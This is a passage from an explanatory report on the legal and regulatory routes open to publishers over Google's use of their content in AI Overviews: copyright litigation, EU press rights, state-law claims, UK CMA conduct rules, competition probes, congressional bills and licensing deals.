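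In a Courier-Herald column after the *Helena* ruling, Brier Dudley suggested that the advertising case might give publishers a stronger basis for their claims. Their argument for standing is simpler there because they use Google's software to sell advertising space and say that its conduct reduced their earnings. A win could bring them damages for lost advertising revenue but would not decide whether Google may use their articles in AI Overviews.

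## Routes outside US antitrust law: copyright, foreign regulators, Congress and licensing

Penske and Chegg could have sued Google for copyright infringement without having to prove an agreement, two products or a market. Under US copyright law, a publisher must show that it owns the copyright in an article and that Google copied a protected part of it. Google would then probably argue fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

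A publisher that wins a copyright suit can recover its losses and the profits Google made from the infringement, or it can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. But statutory damages are generally available only for works registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, and a busy news site may not have registered every article. Since 2024 the Office has let news sites register a month of updates together. Google might argue that articles registered this way count as a single work, because the statute treats all parts of a compilation as one work.

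### Copyright suits over training

The June 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta were less favourable to AI companies than the results suggest. Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. But he did not accept that Anthropic could build a permanent library from pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors suing it had offered little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with those it was trained on.

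In an earlier Delaware case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence. Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing search tool. The ruling helps publishers argue that copying is harder to excuse when the copier competes with the copyright owner, although Ross's tool did not write answers as Gemini does. None of these three decisions binds the judges hearing the cases against Google.

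Writers and illustrators filed the oldest of those cases in California in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their claims about ten AI models, not including Gemini, in September 2025 because they had not connected their works to those models. She let some other claims proceed.

The plaintiffs also want to represent thousands of other authors and artists. At a February 2026 hearing, Lee asked whether it was practical to group so many claims. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that one obstacle is the broad licences Google already holds for content on its platforms. News publishers could face the same problem, since the *Helena* newspapers alleged that site owners who use Google's tools must grant it a permanent, royalty-free licence.

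Two publishers, Hachette and Cengage, asked to join the California case in January 2026. Law360 reported that Google objected, saying they should file their own suit instead of trying to "hijack" this one. In July they filed a suit in New York with the scientific publisher Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Google copied books it had received for limited uses such as Google Books, and scraped others from pirate sites and from behind paywalls.

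The complaint also alleges that Gemini can write a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for $0.39. Chhabria was worried about this kind of competition. It threatens news sites less, because a model cannot report an event that nobody has described to it. Chegg might fit the theory better, since a model trained on its worked solutions can produce any number of new ones. But copyright does not protect the physics or the method of solving a problem, so Chegg would own little beyond the wording of its explanations.

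Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs list Google Search among the products that use the models, but their four claims concern copying works, using those works in training and removing copyright notices. Even a complete victory for them would not decide whether Google may show a summary of *Variety*'s review above its search results.

### Copyright in the answers themselves

Displayed summaries raise a different problem, because copyright protects a writer's expression but not the facts. Google can state in an AI Overview that a film runs for 142 minutes, even if it learned this from *Variety*. *Variety* has a much better claim if the Overview repeats its critic's jokes and follows the review's argument point by point. Mailyn Fidler, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, told CJR that a copyright claim over AI Overviews would be hard to win because Google does not directly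 take the publishers' language.

A summary can infringe copyright without copying whole sentences. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon in New York let news publishers pursue such a claim against Cohere, an AI company. They alleged that Cohere's summaries followed the structure and expression of their articles closely enough to replace them. McMahon ruled only on the complaint, as Mehta did, but publishers can cite her decision against the objection that an AI answer uses new words.

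Google would probably rely on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which an appeals court in New York held that scanning millions of books and showing short snippets was fair use. The court gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. If she finds the date in a snippet, the author might lose a sale, but the author's copyright does not cover the date. The same reasoning would make it hard for *Variety* to recover damages for losing a reader who only wanted a film's running time.

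The experiments that found about 40% fewer clicks would therefore help a copyright plaintiff, but would not be enough. The publisher would have to separate readers who stayed on Google because the overview copied the publisher's expression from those who stayed because the overview gave them a fact. However, an AI Overview is often meant to answer the whole question, whereas Google designed the snippets in the books case so that nobody could read much of a book through them.

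Grounding may also involve copying that the user never sees. A publisher could challenge those internal copies even if the answer contained only facts. Google would have a stronger fair use defence for them than for an answer that closely follows an article.

### Europe's first ruling on AI answers

Unlike US law, EU law gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their articles. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google under that right. CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) says the company objected to answers the Gemini chatbot gave between June 2023 and May 2024, and to the alleged use of its articles in training. A Budapest court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which has not dealt with generative AI before.

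Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats training and grounding separately. He advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. In case the Court disagrees, he considers whether the EU's exception for text and data mining covers training, and finds no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works.

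Grounding, by contrast, is an online use. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a chatbot can infringe those rights by giving an answer that lets readers skip the article, or by getting past a paywall to fetch it. Facts remain free to use. The case concerns the Gemini chatbot, but AI Overviews also rely on grounding, so a judgment along these lines would matter for Search.

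The opinion does not bind the Court, and Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, doubts that the right would be worth much in practice. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he argues that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. Penske, for example, depends on Google for readers, which makes bargaining difficult.

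### Unjust enrichment and other state claims

Penske and Chegg can still bring their unjust enrichment claims in a California court if they file in time. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant received a benefit at the plaintiff's expense and that keeping the benefit without paying would be unfair. Google clearly benefits from publishers' articles. The publishers would have more trouble showing that Google's use is unfair, because they put the pages online for anyone to read and left them open to its crawler.

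The Copyright Act could also block state-law claims. It displaces a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing, and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to copy. A claim can survive if it requires something extra that changes its nature, such as a broken promise to pay. Unfairness alone usually isn't enough, because a copyright owner could call any infringement unfair.

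Google has already won a similar dispute. Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, sued the company in 2019 for showing Genius's transcriptions in a box above the search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of service and on state law, including unjust enrichment. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that the Copyright Act displaced the claims.

Penske's attempt to limit its claim to uses that copyright does not cover may not work. Many courts hold that the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims over the facts and ideas in a written work, even though it does not protect them, because otherwise states could forbid what Congress deliberately left free. A publisher that proved Google had promised to pay would have a stronger state-law claim.

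News publishers could also try a "hot news" claim. The doctrine comes from *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), in which the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking a competitor's fresh war reports and selling them as its own. Courts have since kept it very narrow. In *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall* (2011), an appeals court refused to apply it to a website that reported banks' stock recommendations, partly because the site credited the banks. Google could make a similar argument, since AI Overviews usually link to their sources.

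### The UK's rules for Google Search

British publishers have got further without going to court. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, meaning that it has substantial and entrenched market power there. That status lets the CMA impose rules on Google without finding that it broke the law, and on 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed rules covering publishers' content.

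Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI while staying in ordinary search. The controls must cover grounding and training, including fine-tuning, in Search and in products such as the Gemini chatbot. Google may not lower a publisher's ranking for using these controls. It must also link clearly to the sources of its AI answers and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in those answers.

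The CMA used its power to stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its AI services alongside its traditional search engine. Penske challenged a very similar condition. Google replied, as it did in Mehta's court, that Search is an integrated product. The CMA still required Google to provide the controls in the UK, but not a separate one for each AI feature.

Most of the rules took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to give publishers control over how individual pages are used. *Variety* could then withhold its reviews from AI answers and leave its cinema listings in. Penske can benefit even though it is American, because the rules protect publishers anywhere when Google uses their content in AI answers shown to people in the UK.

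The rules do not require Google to remove an article from a model it has already trained, and they still allow it to use opted-out articles that appear in open-source datasets. Publishers also asked for separate switches for training and grounding, but the CMA thought these would make the system too complicated. Google had objected that separate switches would let publishers accept grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes the AI possible.

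The rules also do not require Google to pay publishers. DMG Media and others wanted the CMA to start work on payment terms at once, because they doubted that publishers could afford to opt out. In its press release, the CMA said it would bring forward measures on a "fair exchange of value" if necessary. For now, it is relying on the opt-out to improve publishers' bargaining position.

A companion rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It requires Google to rank both ordinary results and those in AI features by objective, non-discriminatory criteria. According to the PPA, the magazine publishers' trade body, it also forbids Google from penalising publishers that opt out of AI training or take legal action against the company.

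### Google's new switch

Google announced its separate switch for AI features on the day the CMA imposed the publisher rules, and tested it first with some UK site owners. Site owners can use the switch to opt out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

As announced, the switch controls whether a site appears in AI answers and whether its content is used to ground them. The British rules also cover training. An American publisher that wants to keep its pages out of Gemini's training data has to use Google-Extended as well.

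A site that opts out loses its links in AI Overviews, and Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* warns that the site could also lose its place in Top Stories, the prominent group of current news articles. That would bring back part of the old problem for news publishers, who would have to accept AI use to keep an important place in Search. If this happened in the UK, the CMA might have to decide whether Top Stories counts as an AI feature or as part of ordinary search.

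Publishers also had little information to help them decide whether to opt out. When the switch appeared in June, Google provided figures on how often a site's pages appeared in AI answers. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) notes that Google did not yet provide figures on clicks. A publisher could see that AI Overviews had cited its article 10,000 times without knowing whether the citations had brought it 50 readers or 500.

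### The European Commission and other competition authorities

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). The investigation also covers YouTube videos and whether Google's access to content puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. Google responded that the case "risks stifling innovation", according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025).

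EU law suits the publishers' complaint better than the Sherman Act does. It forbids a dominant company to impose unfair trading conditions, so the Commission would have to show that Google is dominant and that its terms are abusive, but not that Google and publishers had agreed to an exchange. The Commission could then order Google to change its terms and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Publishers would not receive the fine, but they could use the decision to seek damages in national courts.

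Google has complicated the case by letting publishers opt out of its AI answers. In July the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, says the Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher that opts out gives up more as AI answers take up more of the results page.

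Five French publishing groups announced a complaint to the Commission on 29 October. They say their members depend on Google for readers but have no effective control over how it uses their work. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups' public statement contains no traffic figures, though they promise to submit evidence. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing.

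A French press association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In a related case in 2024, the authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments on negotiations with the press, and found that Google had trained its Bard chatbot on publishers' content without telling them.

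Turkey has gone further than the UK on payment. On 8 October its Competition Board issued an interim order that applies while it investigates Google. Google must let news publishers refuse AI use of their content without losing visibility elsewhere on Google, and must offer them terms that reflect the content's economic value. According to Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, the announcement included no deadline, no explanation of how Google should comply, and no method for working out what an article is worth to an AI answer.

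### Bills in Congress

Mehta called the economic harm from innovation an issue for Congress, where members have introduced several relevant bills. None of the bills described here appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The COPIED Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich reintroduced in April 2025, comes closest to what Penske wanted. The bill would let publishers attach information to an article showing its origin. An AI company would then need the owner's consent to train on the article or use it to generate content, and would have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment. Because the bill covers generating content as well as training, it could apply to grounding.

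In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without their express prior consent. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the same month, would help copyright owners find out whether a company had trained AI on their work, but would not require consent or payment.

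An older proposal, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have let news publishers negotiate jointly with the largest platforms. Antitrust law might otherwise treat publishers who did this as an illegal cartel. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither became law. Collective bargaining would directly address the race to the bottom that Penske described, because no publisher would have to fear that its competitors would stay in AI Overviews after it left.

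After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay news organisations C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. A similar American law might lead Google to pay publishers, but Google could instead use less news in its AI answers. Some publishers might welcome that, but it would not bring them any money.

### Licensing deals with Google

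A publisher can be paid without a court ruling or a new law if Google wants its content enough to sign a contract. In 2024 Google signed a deal, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, for access to Reddit posts. In January 2025 it agreed to take a feed of current news from the Associated Press for its Gemini chatbot.

In December 2025 Google announced a pilot that paid news publishers, including *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *Der Spiegel*, to take part in tests of AI features in Google News, such as article summaries and audio briefings. Those deals were not a general licence for AI Overviews. The newer pilot with roughly 100 publishers covers AI Overviews, so it is closer to what Penske sought.

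Google chooses its partners, so a publisher outside the pilots has no right to join. A publisher's bargaining power depends on how easily Google could replace its articles. An exclusive *Variety* interview might be hard to replace, but Google could summarise a film's plot from dozens of other sites. The new switch should help publishers of distinctive material, since they can now threaten to withdraw it from AI answers without leaving Search. But few sites seem to have opted out, so the threat may not yet put much pressure on Google.

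Prices elsewhere vary widely. Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year for AI uses of its content. The hypothetical magazine in the traffic calculation would need at most about $62,000 a year to replace its lost advertising revenue. Google could perhaps afford small licences at that price, but negotiating thousands of them separately would be slow and expensive. This is one argument for collective bargaining or standard rates.

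### How the routes compare

The UK rules offer the quickest relief to a publisher that wants to stay in Search and refuse AI uses. A publisher that wants money will probably do better with a licence if it has unusual content, and with a copyright suit if it can show that Google copied its wording. Evidence of lost traffic would help more with regulators and Congress than in a copyright suit, where readers getting facts from an AI answer doesn't count as a loss.

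| Route | What someone must show | What publishers could gain | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright: training | Google copied their works, and fair use does not apply | Damages or an injunction | Authors and book publishers have sued Google |
| US copyright: AI answers | The answer copies protected expression, and fair use does not apply | Damages or an injunction | The Cohere ruling let a similar claim proceed |
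| Unjust enrichment | Google unfairly kept a benefit, and copyright law does not displace the claim | A fair price or a share of profits | Mehta did not rule on the merits |
| UK conduct rules | Nothing, to use the controls | Control over AI uses, data and clearer links | Most duties took effect on 3 December |
| EU competition law | Google abused a dominant position | Better terms, and possibly damages later | The Commission is investigating |
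| Congress | Enough votes to pass a bill | A right to consent, payment or joint bargaining | No relevant bill appears to have passed |
| Licensing | Google values the content enough to pay | A negotiated fee | Google is paying selected publishers |
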